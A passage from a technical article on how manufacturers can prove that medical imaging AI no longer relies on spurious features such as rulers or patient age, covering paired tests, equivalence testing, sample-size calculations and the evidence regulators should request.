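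3. To measure the encoding, they froze each model's shared layers and trained a new age predictor on them. A network trained only to predict age had an average error of 6.4 years, and always guessing the mean age gave an error of 13.6 years.
4. They measured how much each model's true-positive and false-positive rates varied with age.
5. They calculated the rank correlation between encoding and unfairness across the models, leaving out those that had become too inaccurate.

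If models that encode age more strongly are also less fair, the researchers conclude that a shortcut causes some of the unfairness. To check the method, they repeated it on training data in which they had strengthened or removed the age difference between patients with and without effusion. In the table, a positive correlation means that models that encoded age more strongly tended to be less fair.

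| Training data | Difference in mean age | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Age difference strengthened | 11.2 years | 0.67 | < 0.001 |
| Age difference removed | about 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |

The test responded as it should. The experiment also shows that how strongly a model encodes age reveals little about whether it uses age. Brown and colleagues compared models trained on the second and third datasets that encoded age about equally strongly, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe for age would have given both groups roughly the same score. Yet performance differed by an average of 47% per decade of age in the models trained on the strengthened data, and by only 1.6% in those trained on the balanced data.

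They also tested whether race affected the detection of enlarged hearts. Models that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (correlation 0.47), and some models were fairer than the original and no less accurate. A developer can therefore use the method to diagnose a problem and to choose a better model.

The last case was a skin model that recognised acne less often in older patients. The researchers concluded that shortcut learning did not appear to be the cause, although patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others and the model encoded age strongly. They based this on a correlation of 0.18, with a p-value of 0.07. Their conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the correlation was almost as strong as the 0.22 in the original effusion data, which they counted as evidence of a shortcut, although only the effusion result was significant at the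 usual 5% level.

Shortcut testing requires training many models, which normally only the developer can do. It also shows what a network tends to learn from a dataset, not what the finished product does with a given patient. Because it measures fairness, it can miss an effect that harms all age groups equally. It is most useful for attributes that testers can't edit; for a ruler, a paired test is simpler and more direct.

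### Making the bias stronger on purpose

Scientists at the FDA have compared corrections using bias amplification, which deliberately creates a series of models with increasing bias. Developers can apply each correction to these models. A correction that works on a mild shortcut may fail on a strong one, and a test at a single level of bias wouldn't show this.

The scientists amplified the bias either by selecting training data so that the disease was more common in one group of patients than in another, or by training the network to recognise the group before training it to detect the disease. They demonstrated both methods on models that detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs, with groups defined by sex or race, and compared four existing corrections.

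As the bias increased, the models reported the disease much more often in one group than in the other, but the difference in AUC between the groups hardly changed. The AUC is therefore as unsuitable here as in the ink study.

These experiments can help a developer choose a correction, but they don't replace a test of the product, because a method that works well on an artificial bias may still fail on the model and artifact the assessor has to judge.

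### Objections to edited images

A pasted ruler may look unnatural, so the model could be reacting to its sharp outline or odd lighting. Developers can check for this by pasting a neutral object of the same size in the same way and seeing whether the output changes as much. DeGrave and colleagues did something similar when they compared swapped markers with random patches. A clinic can get more convincing evidence without editing images by photographing each new lesion twice, with and without a ruler, using the same camera and lighting.

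Poor editing can also hide reliance on the feature, if the model doesn't respond to a crude copy of a ruler as it would to a real one. To check this, testers can run the same pairs through the uncorrected model. If it reacts strongly, as Nauta and colleagues' model did to pasted patches, the edits are realistic enough to trigger the shortcut, so a weak reaction after the correction is evidence that the model relies on the feature less. If the uncorrected model doesn't react either, the test can't show that the correction worked.

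Image generators can produce a realistic counterfactual, a version of the same image with one feature changed, but they may change other features too. Suppose a generator was trained on radiographs in which patients with pacemakers usually have enlarged hearts. When it removes the pacemaker, it might also draw a smaller heart. The heart-failure score would then fall because of the smaller heart, which is a valid reason, and the tester would wrongly attribute the drop to the pacemaker.

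Testers can limit such changes by letting the generator redraw only the area around the pacemaker and copying every other pixel from the original. They can also have the generator redraw a similar area without a pacemaker and measure how much the output changes. Radiologists who don't know which version they are looking at can check whether the heart or lungs have changed. None of this works well for age or sex, because the feature and the anatomy overlap, so shortcut testing may be the better option for them.

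Diffuse features such as brightness have no outline to cut out, but they are less of a problem for paired tests than for heatmaps because a tester can change the brightness of a whole image without knowing which pixels the model uses. Making an image too bright can erase detail, but lost detail wasn't the main cause of the uncorrected radiograph model's failure in Pahde and colleagues' experiment. The same network was right 79% of the time on the brightened images after correction, compared with 44% before.

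Real scanners also differ in ways other than brightness, such as noise, contrast and image processing, so a test that changes only brightness doesn't show whether the model relies on those other differences. For a broader test, technicians can process the same raw recording with different manufacturers' software, or obtain images of the same patients from two scanners when there is already a medical reason to do so.

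The most serious limitation of a paired test is that it covers only the features that someone has named precisely. *Reveal to Revise* describes a set of hand radiographs for estimating bone age, in which a lead letter "L" marks the left side. The images show all hands at a similar size, so the letter looks larger beside a young child's hand, and a model can use the letter's relative size to estimate age. A tester who only adds or removes the letter, without changing its size, might miss this.

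Assessors can partly make up for this by using detection methods to suggest features to test, which these methods do well. Heatmap clusters, mislabelled images and falls in performance at new sites can all add candidates to the list, and so can even a random edit, as Nauta and colleagues found with rulers. A model that passes a paired test for every feature on the list is corrected for those features, in the forms tested. If a clinic later reports a new artifact, the developer has to add it to the list and test the model again.

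## How many cases the proof needs

A paired test on a handful of photographs may find no flips even though the model still relies on rulers. To interpret that result, an assessor needs to know how large an effect the test could have missed. This depends on the number of cases, especially in the rarest group, which is usually melanomas in the ruler example.

### Why "no significant difference" proves little

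Finding no statistically significant difference between a corrected model's accuracy with and without the feature does not show that the reliance has gone, though developers often conclude that it has. An ordinary significance test is based on the assumption that there is no difference, and developers can reject that assumption only if chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one observed. If they can't reject it, there may be no difference, or there may be too few cases to reveal one.

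Suppose a corrected model classifies 38 of 40 lesions correctly without a ruler, and 34 of 40 other lesions correctly with one. Accuracy is 10 percentage points lower with the ruler, but the p-value is about 0.14, so the difference isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 23.

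A test of this size would usually miss a serious problem. If rulers lowered accuracy from 90% to 80%, a test with 40 lesions per group would find a significant difference only about one time in four. Fewer lesions would lower that chance further, so a developer who wants to report "no significant difference" benefits from collecting less data.

*Adversarial debiasing for age-equitable diabetes prediction* shows how little can be proved with small groups. The researchers used adversarial training to make a diabetes model perform more equally across age groups, but their test sets contained only 9 to 13 diabetic patients over 50. One patient could therefore change the model's sensitivity in that group by 8 to 11 points. Over five random splits of the data, the gap between age groups shrank by an average of 2.5 points. It shrank in three splits, grew in one and stayed the same in one, and the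 researchers concede that they can't distinguish the improvement from chance.

### Reversing the burden of proof

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the remaining effect is at least as large as the equivalence margin. The manufacturer has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption, so a small sample hurts its case instead of helping it. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) compares an "optimist", who presumes that a model is fair, with a "pessimist", who presumes that it isn't. With very small groups, the data can rarely overturn either presumption.

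Watson, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments*, recommend equivalence tests for medical AI. They use the standard procedure, two one-sided tests, which Lakens (2017) explains in the primer *Equivalence Tests*. For a difference in sensitivity between melanomas with and without rulers, it works as follows:

1. Before testing, set a margin δ, such as 5 percentage points.
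2. Measure the difference d (sensitivity with a ruler minus sensitivity without) and its standard error SE, which indicates how much d would vary from sample to sample.
3. Test whether the true difference could be −δ or lower. Reject this if (d + δ) ÷ SE is above 1.645.
4. Test whether the true difference could be +δ or higher. Reject this if (d − δ) ÷ SE is below −1.645.
5. Conclude that the groups are equivalent only if both tests reject.

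The value 1.645 gives each test a 5% risk of a false rejection. Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval for the difference must lie entirely between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on one side.

For example, suppose a model detects 552 of 620 melanomas in images with a ruler (89.0%) and 561 of 620 in images without one (90.5%). The difference is −1.5 points, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The two test values are 2.06 and −3.75, so both tests reject their null hypotheses. The 90% interval runs from −4.3 to +1.4 points, so the manufacturer has shown that the difference is smaller than 5 points.

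If sensitivity had instead been 88% with a ruler and 91% without, an ordinary test would have found no significant difference (p = 0.08). But the 90% interval would have run from −5.9 to −0.1 points, so the equivalence test would have failed. A developer could report the lack of a significant difference as a success, although the data don't exclude a loss greater than the margin.

The flip rate and the average absolute effect can't be negative, so they need only the upper test. The manufacturer passes if the one-sided 95% upper limit is below the margin. *Making 'null effects' informative* explains that no test can prove an effect is exactly zero, which is another reason a claim of correction needs a margin.

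### From margin to sample size

If a paired test finds no flips in n independent pairs, the 95% upper limit for the true flip rate is the rate p at which such a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 300 pairs, p is 1.0%. A quick approximation for p is 3 ÷ n. The table gives the number of pairs needed to show that the flip rate is below a margin, depending on how many flips the test finds.

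| Flips found | Margin 5% | Margin 2% | Margin 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 149 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 313 | 628 |

These are minimum numbers, and a good model can still fail. A model with a true flip rate of 0.5% is well within a margin of 1%, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 pairs without a flip. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the manufacturer would need just under 2,000 pairs and could accept up to 12 flips.

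Accuracy in small groups is even less certain. If a model is right in 36 of 40 cases in its worst group, its measured accuracy there is 90%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 76% to 97%. An assessor who requires at least 85% can't tell from these cases whether the model meets the requirement.

Comparing two separate groups takes the most data. If the true sensitivities are p₁ and p₂ and don't differ, the number of diseased cases needed in each group is

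n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ δ².

The value 1.282 gives the test 80% power, so a truly equivalent model has an 80% chance of passing. With 90% sensitivity in both groups and a margin of 5 points, n is about 620. If one lesion in twenty is a melanoma, the manufacturer would need over 12,000 lesions with rulers and as many without. Halving the margin quadruples these numbers. If rulers really lower sensitivity from 90% to 88%, the model is still within the margin, but showing this takes more than 1,300 melanomas per group.

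Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a similar formula for the ordinary test. Here it would require about 565 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point gap. The formula is designed for an outsider who wants to show that a model is unfair, and the researchers note that developers auditing their own models might prefer to swap the hypotheses so that they can conclude the model is fair.

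A large test set can still contain too few relevant cases. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* discusses a model for acute kidney injury whose development requires at least 511 patients. A random sample of that size would include only about 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients, and not all of them would have the condition.

High overall accuracy also guarantees little about accuracy on a small group. If a model is right 95% of the time and one photograph in seven contains a ruler, its accuracy on photographs with rulers could be as low as 65%. If only one in twenty contains a ruler, it could be zero. Published studies seldom report the subgroup results needed to check. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* reviewed 545 studies of radiology products and found that only 77 reported performance by sex, age or race.

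### Setting the margin

The margin should be based on the harm that the remaining effect would cause. Suppose a clinic photographs 2,000 benign moles with rulers each year, and its doctors would accept at most 10 additional needless excisions because of the ruler. The margin for moles is then 10 ÷ 2,000, or 0.5%, and the manufacturer can prove that the effect is within it by testing 598 pairs and finding no flips. If the same clinic sees 100 melanomas with rulers a year and would accept one additional missed cancer every two years, the margin for melanomas is also 0.5%, but the clinic would need about six years to collect 598 melanomas.

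Melanomas therefore tend to need a strict margin because missing one is dangerous, but they are also the scarcest cases. A manufacturer may be tempted to relax the margin until the available data are sufficient. If it does, it should state how many more missed cancers this allows, so that the assessor and clinicians can judge whether that is acceptable.

Rules of thumb from other fields can allow too much harm. Watson and colleagues demonstrate their method with the four-fifths rule, a guideline from American employment law under which one group's rate should be at least 80% of another's, but they warn against adopting it for medical models. If a model detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in the other, the ratio is exactly 0.8, but few doctors would accept 19 more missed cancers. If doctors would accept at most 5 more, the ratio has to be at least 0.947.

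How strict a ratio margin is also depends on whether it applies to successes or failures. Watson and colleagues consider a model for the recurrence of bowel cancer that missed 7.3% of recurrences. Data from 4,230 patients were enough to show that sensitivity in two ethnic groups was within the four-fifths margin. They had almost no chance of showing the same for the share of recurrences missed, because 7.3% would have to stay between about 5.8% and 9.1%. A margin in percentage points avoids this problem, since a 2-point change in sensitivity is also a 2-point change in the share of recurrences missed.

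The manufacturer also has to fix the margin before testing. Pahde and colleagues' best correction of the radiograph model left an accuracy gap of 3 points, which is too large for a margin of 2 points but might pass with a margin of 5. A manufacturer that already knew the result could argue plausibly for either margin. Watson and colleagues also recommend reporting the estimate and its confidence interval, so that an assessor who disagrees with the margin can apply another.

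### What spoils the calculation

These sample sizes assume that every case provides independent information. Photographs of the same patient often don't, because a model that makes a mistake on one is likely to repeat it on the others. A common approximation divides the number of photographs by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of photographs per patient and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 300 pairs from 60 patients, five from each, and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 100. If the test finds no flips, the upper limit for the flip rate is then about 3% instead of 1%.

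The simplest way to keep the cases independent is to use one randomly chosen photograph per patient. Adding different rulers to copies of the same photograph doesn't increase the number of patients. Winkler and colleagues added each of six scale bars to images of 130 lesions, which produced 780 edited images but still only 130 independent lesions.

If a manufacturer must pass all ten tests to claim that it has corrected a model for ten features, testing that many features doesn't increase the risk of a false claim. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a model that is truly corrected for all ten features has only an 11% chance of passing every test. To raise that chance to 80%, the manufacturer would need about 1,110 diseased cases per group instead of 620.

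If the manufacturer can instead test 20 features and claim success for those that pass, false claims become likely. If every feature's remaining effect is exactly at the margin, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tests. For a flip-rate margin of 1%, it raises the number of clean pairs needed per feature from 299 to 597.

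The FDA's non-binding guidance *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) recommends that manufacturers plan a statistical adjustment in advance if they make several performance claims. The FDA expects a subgroup to be large enough for a significance test only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. A claim that a model works equally well on images with and without rulers is arguably such a claim.

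The same adjustment has the opposite effect in an ordinary test. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applied the Bonferroni correction when comparing many groups of patients with everyone else. This is sensible when the aim is to avoid false alarms, but it makes real differences harder to detect. In the earlier example of a fall from 90% to 80% with 40 lesions per group, adjusting for 20 comparisons would reduce the chance of detecting the fall to about 4%, from 24% without the adjustment. A developer could then report "no significant difference after correction for multiple testing", which sounds more rigorous than an unadjusted result but is weaker evidence that there is no difference.

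Adding cases after a disappointing result also gives the manufacturer a second chance to pass. Suppose a manufacturer finds one flip in 299 pairs, adds 174 more pairs to reach the 473 in the table, and finds no more flips. Under this procedure, a model with a true flip rate of 1% has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. The manufacturer should fix the sample size in advance or use a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

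Choosing a correction with the same data later used to prove that it works can mislead even more. Suppose a developer tries ten corrections, each with a true accuracy of 85% in the worst group, and tests them on 40 cases from that group. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 93% on average. Corrections of the same model usually share many errors, which reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. Choosing on separate validation data avoids this problem, but Delzer and Bender found that the choice becomes unreliable when that data contains very few minority cases.

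The FDA discourages repeated use of test data, and in its companion guidance on clinical performance, the FDA encourages manufacturers to use new, independent cases if they have trained the algorithm between tests. This applies to most corrections, since they involve retraining. For manufacturers that still want to reuse cases, the FDA recommends these controls:

- selecting cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time;
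- limiting how often they use each case;
- keeping developers away from the test data and all but summary results;
- logging every use of the data;
- reporting results separately for reused and new cases.

If the model does much better on the reused cases, the developers may have tuned the correction to them.

### When the critical cases are rare

Paired tests usually need far fewer cases because each lesion is compared with itself. For a paired difference in sensitivity, the flip rate replaces the expression in square brackets in the sample-size formula. If adding a ruler changes the decision for 6% of melanomas, equally often in each direction, about 210 melanomas are enough to show that sensitivity changes by less than 5 points. Two separate groups would need about 620 each. But a flip rate of 6% might be unacceptable, so the manufacturer should test that rate against a separate margin.

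Pairing also changes which cases a manufacturer has to find. If it can add rulers to photographs convincingly, it needs melanoma photographs, but they don't have to include a ruler already. For features that nobody can edit, such as age, it still has to find real patients in each group.

Targeted collection can help with these. If sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 5 points, a comparison of separate groups needs at least about 310 melanomas with the feature, however many there are without it. Singh and colleagues recommend collecting cases in proportion to how variable the results are in each group. If sensitivity is 90% in one group and 70% in the other, about 60% of the diseased cases should come from the second group.

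The FDA allows manufacturers to add difficult cases deliberately, as long as they don't choose them based on how the device performed on them. Such a collection can't show how the model performs in ordinary practice, so the FDA suggests also reporting results for consecutive patients from each site.

Pooling data from several hospitals is often the only way to collect enough melanomas. In its draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA gives three geographically diverse U.S. sites as an example of what may be suitable for validation. It also recommends that test data generally come from sites not used in development. In companion guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to justify pooling both statistically and clinically.

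Pooling results across sites can hide a failure at one of them. If ten clinics contribute equal numbers of cases and rulers flip 8% of decisions at one clinic but none at the others, the overall flip rate is 0.8%, below a margin of 1%. That one clinic may use a different ruler that the correction doesn't cover. Manufacturers should therefore report each site's results, even if a site has too few cases for a separate proof.

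If none of this produces enough cases, the manufacturer can make a narrower claim. Suppose it tests a corrected model on a set like Winkler and colleagues', with 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, and adding a ruler flips no decisions. It can then claim with 95% confidence that rulers change fewer than 3% of decisions on benign moles. For melanomas the upper limit is 12%, so the manufacturer would have to tell users that rulers might still cause the model to miss a substantial number of cancers.

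## The evidence an assessor should require

A manufacturer's claim to have corrected a model is a claim about the model's outputs, so the proof has to be a test of those outputs. To interpret the test, the assessor also needs to know which feature the manufacturer changed, what margin it set, which cases it used and how long the result will stay valid. The table lists nine items in the order an assessor would ask for them. A gap near the top can make the later items worthless. For example, without a margin, the assessor can't tell whether a flip rate of 1% is a pass.

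| Evidence to request | Failure it guards against | Not sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The feature, its known forms and how the manufacturer found it | The test covers one kind of ruler, but the model reacts to another | A statement that developers looked for bias |
| 2. The claim and its margin, dated before the test | The manufacturer picks a margin that fits the result | "No significant difference" |
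| 3. The correction, and all the data that went into making or choosing it | The test reuses cases that shaped the correction | The name of a recognised method |
| 4. Reliance tests on locked data | The model still uses a feature that the detector can't find | A low detection score or a cleaner heatmap |
| 5. Performance on cases without the feature | Collateral damage | Average accuracy or AUC alone |
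| 6. A search for replacement shortcuts, with detectors that played no part in the correction | The model switches from rulers to ink | The old ruler detector, run again |
| 7. Results from a new site | The correction works only with the developer's own cameras and rulers | An overall AUC, with no count of photographs with rulers |
| 8. Triggers for retesting | Reliance returns after an update | A promise to retest after "major changes" |
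| 9. Monitoring in use | Clinics introduce new artifacts or habits | Waiting for complaints |

No law or standard prescribes this list, but a notified body can request each item under its general power to ask for further evidence.

### The feature, the claim and the correction

"Rulers" is too vague a name for the feature. The file should list the types of ruler the manufacturer tested, count them in each diagnosis and report every other candidate the search found, including those the developers dismissed. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) suggests ranking such candidates by the severity of the possible harm, its likelihood and the chance of noticing the error in time. Its example, an audit of a hip-fracture detector, scored severity and likelihood from 1 to 4, with a likelihood of 4 meaning several times a day and 1 meaning at most once in six months. The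 auditors left out the chance of noticing the error because clinics couldn't easily notice most of the errors.

Liu and colleagues warn that the combined number ranks risks and does not measure safety. A manufacturer can therefore use it to justify testing the effect of rulers before that of pen marks, but not to justify ignoring pen marks.

In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) name three sources for the margin: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of people who know the setting. In cancer screening, they would consider how well human experts do the same task and how closely a clinician checks the software. A manufacturer could, for instance, show dermatologists the same lesions with and without a ruler and measure how often their decisions change.

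The description of the correction should cover the method, the source of the feature labels and the data on which developers compared versions. Liu and colleagues consider full access to the training data a low priority for an audit, because errors on those data often have little to do with errors in use. They ask for a datasheet that describes how the data were collected and labelled. For a corrected model, the datasheet should also say which patients' images the developers used to fit the correction, which to choose between versions and which to test the result. Otherwise the assessor can't tell whether the test data were locked, meaning that developers couldn't access them until they had finalized the model, the decision threshold and the test plan.

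### Tests of the corrected model

The paired test on locked data is the central evidence, and ordinary performance figures can't replace it. Liu and colleagues reproduce results for a model that detected pneumothorax with an AUC of 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on radiographs with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without one. The overall figure did not show that the model was weaker on patients without a drain, who needed it most because patients with a drain are already receiving treatment.

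An assessor should also check the threshold separately. *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022), a Lancet Digital Health editorial on the hip-fracture audit, reports that the detector's sensitivity fell at the threshold its developers had fixed in advance. A correction can cause the same problem by raising or lowering all of a model's scores. If the manufacturer sets a new threshold to compensate, it has to do so before the locked test and then report flips, sensitivity and specificity at that threshold.

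The search for replacement shortcuts can start with reading the errors. The hip-fracture auditors noticed that many of the misclassified patients had abnormal bones or joints. They labelled all such cases in the data and found an error rate of 50% among them, compared with 2.5% overall. Liu and colleagues treat subgroup results of this kind as leads, because the groups are small and searching many groups will produce false alarms. The manufacturer should follow up each serious lead with enough cases to confirm or reject it, and with a paired test if the suspected shortcut is an artifact that someone can add or remove.

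Detection scores help an assessor decide what to test, and they can expose a failed correction. If a manufacturer claims to have removed all information about rulers from a layer, and a new probe still detects rulers there with an AUROC of 0.90, the claim is false. The same score wouldn't count against last-layer retraining, which leaves the earlier layers unchanged. But a low score doesn't show that the model ignores rulers, whichever method the manufacturer used.

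### New sites, updates and daily use

An assessor will usually have to ask for results from a new site. Niemiec (2022), in *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety*, found that European guidance on clinical evaluation gave general advice on study quality but did not specifically address the lack of external validation or multi-site studies. The new site should use different cameras and rulers, and the file should state how many of the site's photographs contain a ruler. Hawkins and colleagues also want developers to define which imaging devices a screening system may receive images from, since performance can differ between devices.

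A useful list of triggers names the event and the test that follows it:

- After any further training, even of the last layer alone, the manufacturer repeats the full paired test on new locked cases.
- After a change of threshold, it recalculates the flips from the stored outputs, which requires no new photographs.
- After a change in cropping or other image processing, it runs the stored pairs again.
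- When clinics start to use a new camera or type of ruler, it collects pairs with that equipment.
- When a user reports a new artifact, it adds the artifact to the list of features and tests for it.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, describes "continuous recertification". When conditions change, monitoring data from the live system can trigger an update to the evidence and a new safety evaluation.

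Manufacturers should agree the monitoring plan before the product is in use. *State of the AI* describes a radiology programme that began in 2019 to develop algorithms for its own clinical practice but did not monitor them in earnest until the spring of 2024. Each algorithm then got its own plan, with performance targets and a risk analysis.

Monitoring accuracy is difficult because clinics often don't record every patient's final diagnosis. For the skin classifier, the manufacturer could instead track how often each clinic's photographs contain a ruler, and how often the model reports melanoma with and without one. A difference between the two melanoma rates doesn't prove that the model relies on the ruler, since doctors may use rulers for more worrying lesions. But a sudden change in that difference is a good reason to repeat the paired test.

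### A fictional file

Suppose a manufacturer seeks certification for a skin-lesion classifier that had learned to associate rulers with melanoma. The manufacturer corrected the model by projecting out a ruler direction and fine-tuning the later layers. In the summary of its file, it first reports that the ruler detector's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.52, then concludes that the correction has "eliminated ruler bias". The table shows the rest of the file.

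| Item | What the file contains | Assessor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Three types of ruler, found by clustering heatmaps | Clear, but the intended clinics use five types |
| Claim | Rulers change fewer than 2% of decisions, with a margin dated before the test | Acceptable form, but no reason for using the same margin for moles and melanomas |
| Correction | Method, layer, labels and a list of the patients used | Sufficient |
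| Reliance | 24 flips in 400 pairs (6%), one lesion per patient | Fails |
| Clean cases | Specificity 88% → 87%, sensitivity 91% → 90%, permitted fall 2 points | Promising, but 100 melanomas are too few to prove it |
| Replacement shortcuts | The ruler detector, run again | Missing |
| New site | AUC of 0.93 on 500 photographs, 20 of them with rulers | Says almost nothing about rulers |
| Updates | Retest after "major changes" | Too vague |
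| Monitoring | Yearly report on accuracy | Too slow, and not specific to rulers |

The paired test covered 300 moles and 100 melanomas. Adding a ruler changed 21 moles from "benign" to "melanoma" and 3 melanomas from "melanoma" to "benign". The same test had produced 120 flips before the correction, so the correction removed four fifths of them. However, the 90% confidence interval for the remaining flip rate runs from about 4% to 8%, entirely above the 2% margin. Testing more photographs with the same model would therefore be very unlikely to support the claim that it has been corrected.

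The AUROC of 0.52 doesn't contradict this result, as the model's own decision shows when used as a crude ruler detector. With rulers added, the model reported melanoma in 18 more of the 400 photographs (21 minus 3), which is 4.5 percentage points more often. The AUROC of such a yes-or-no detector is

0.5 + 0.045 ÷ 2 = 0.52.

One could therefore expect an AUROC near chance from a model that still changes 6% of its decisions because of a ruler.

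For moles alone, the flip rate is 7%. A clinic that photographs 1,000 moles with rulers each year would get about 70 false alarms because of the ruler, while the manufacturer's margin allows 20. For melanomas, 3 flips in 100 could reflect a true rate from about 1% to 8%, so the test doesn't show whether the model meets the margin for them. Accuracy at the new site can't resolve this, because it would have changed by at most 4 points even if the ruler had reversed all 20 decisions on photographs with rulers.

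The assessor should reject the claim of correction and should not certify the classifier for photographs with rulers. That leaves three ways to proceed.

The assessor is right to refuse if the manufacturer stands by its claim, or if the intended clinics can't work without rulers in their images and the manufacturer has no better correction.

The manufacturer can restrict the intended use to photographs without rulers if clinics can take a second picture without one and measure the lesion separately. A warning in the instructions is weak protection, so the software should use a detector to reject images that contain a ruler, a task detectors do well. If the detector caught 95% of photographs with rulers and the model changed its decision on 6% of those it missed, rulers would affect the decision on 0.3% of all photographs that contain one. The manufacturer would have to test this too, because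 the rulers that the detector misses may not be typical. Liu and colleagues add that a restriction works only if staff can identify the excluded cases before the software analyses them, and that it can create a two-tier service if the excluded patients get worse care. That concern is small for a ruler, which staff can move out of the frame, but it would be serious for a restriction by skin tone or age.

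Further work is the best option, because the correction has already removed most of the effect. The manufacturer could retrain with rulers beside both moles and melanomas, cover all five types and search for other shortcuts. It would then need new locked cases, since its developers have seen the results on the old ones. To meet the 2% margin for each diagnosis, it would need at least 149 moles and 149 melanomas with no flips. More cases would be preferable, so that a good model doesn't fail by chance.

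If the retrained model produced no flips in 149 pairs of each kind, the assessor could accept the claim about reliance even if the detector's AUROC were still 0.97.

### How existing proposals compare

Of the several proposed ways to organise evidence about medical AI, the medical algorithmic audit by Liu and colleagues has the most in common with the nine items. It begins with the intended use and a map of possible failures, collects documents and data, tests the system and ends with a decision and a date for the next audit. The tests include subgroup analysis and deliberate changes to the input, such as swapped laterality markers on a radiograph. Its definition of an error is unusually helpful for shortcuts because it includes right answers reached through a clearly flawed process, which signal a high risk of wrong answers later. But the audit has no margin for a remaining effect, and Liu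 and colleagues say that the analysis of failures is meant to guide thinking, not to establish whether a system is acceptable.

CORE-MD, an EU-funded research project on evidence for medical devices, proposed basing the amount of clinical evidence required on a risk score from 4 to 12. The score combines how well users can understand and oversee the software, how independent its testing was, and how serious the clinical decision is. Software that suggests a diagnosis counts as lower-risk only if it is restricted to non-serious conditions, so a melanoma classifier would need extensive clinical evaluation before approval. The project found that 80% of the experts it consulted supported a scoring system, but the proposal has no official status.

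CORE-MD scores software on how independent its tests are, from worst for software tested only in the setting that supplied its training data to best for software tested with different equipment, centres and patients. The project justifies this partly by the danger of spurious correlations. Software that relies on a shortcut that works at every centre would still get the best score, so the assessor needs the paired test as well.

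An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a written argument that a system is safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Hawkins and colleagues provide templates for machine learning, drawn as diagrams that link a main claim to narrower claims and finally to test results. For the fictional classifier, the main claim would be that rulers change fewer than 2% of decisions. The paired test supports this claim directly if the added rulers look real, an assumption the diagram would record. The AUROC supports only the claim that a linear probe can't find rulers in one layer. A diagram makes it easy to see that nothing connects this to the main claim.

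*Ethical Assurance* (2021) points out that people usually develop templates from similar cases, so a template may not suit a different setting. A template written for an editable artifact such as a ruler would not work for age or sex. A neat diagram can also make weak evidence look organised, so the assessor still has to judge each test.

### Explanations or clinical validation

Researchers disagree about whether regulators should ask for explanations of a model's output. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue for rigorous internal and external validation instead. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* cautions against requiring explanations of black-box models, because developers would have to produce them with a separate method after training. The Decoder, a news site, quotes Harvard researcher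 Rajpurkar as saying heatmaps are "not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions".

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, defend explanations against seven common criticisms. They accept that explanations can't replace clinical validation, but call the choice between the two a false dichotomy. Clinical trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those in ordinary practice. An explanation may show that a model is medically implausible before anyone spends money on a trial. Explanations are also easier to interpret for health records than for images. If an explanation highlights blood glucose in a health record, a doctor can judge whether that makes sense, but when a heatmap highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place.

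The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner also co-wrote "The medical algorithmic audit", which recommends heatmaps for exploring errors but warns that such tools are not powerful for assessing risk on their own. Cinà and colleagues would be unlikely to object to either point.

Neither heatmaps nor clinical validation proves that a model has been corrected. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps raise false alarms, and clinical validation can miss a shortcut that is as common among the trial's patients as in the training data. A third kind of evidence, the paired test, measures the feature's effect on the output without explaining how the model works or following what happens to patients.

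Supporters of clinical validation could reply that patient outcomes matter more than whether the model relies on a spurious feature. If a good trial showed that patients did better with the fictional classifier, despite its false alarms, refusing a certificate could harm them. That is a strong argument for allowing the product in clinics like those in the trial. But the trial wouldn't show that the manufacturer has corrected the model, and the benefit may disappear in a clinic that uses rulers differently.

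### Cost, trade secrets and capacity

Manufacturers can object that this evidence costs too much. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for software that detects pedestrians and brakes a car, followed the process by Hawkins and colleagues, which produces 34 pieces of evidence. CORE-MD also warns that excessive demands could keep useful products from patients. But much of the list overlaps with the technical documentation that manufacturers must already prepare, and a paired test on 400 lesions takes only 800 runs of the model. The main expense is finding enough melanomas with a confirmed diagnosis. If a disease is too rare for that, the manufacturer can make a narrower claim and tell users what the data don't show. This lowers the cost but leaves patients with rare diseases less protected.

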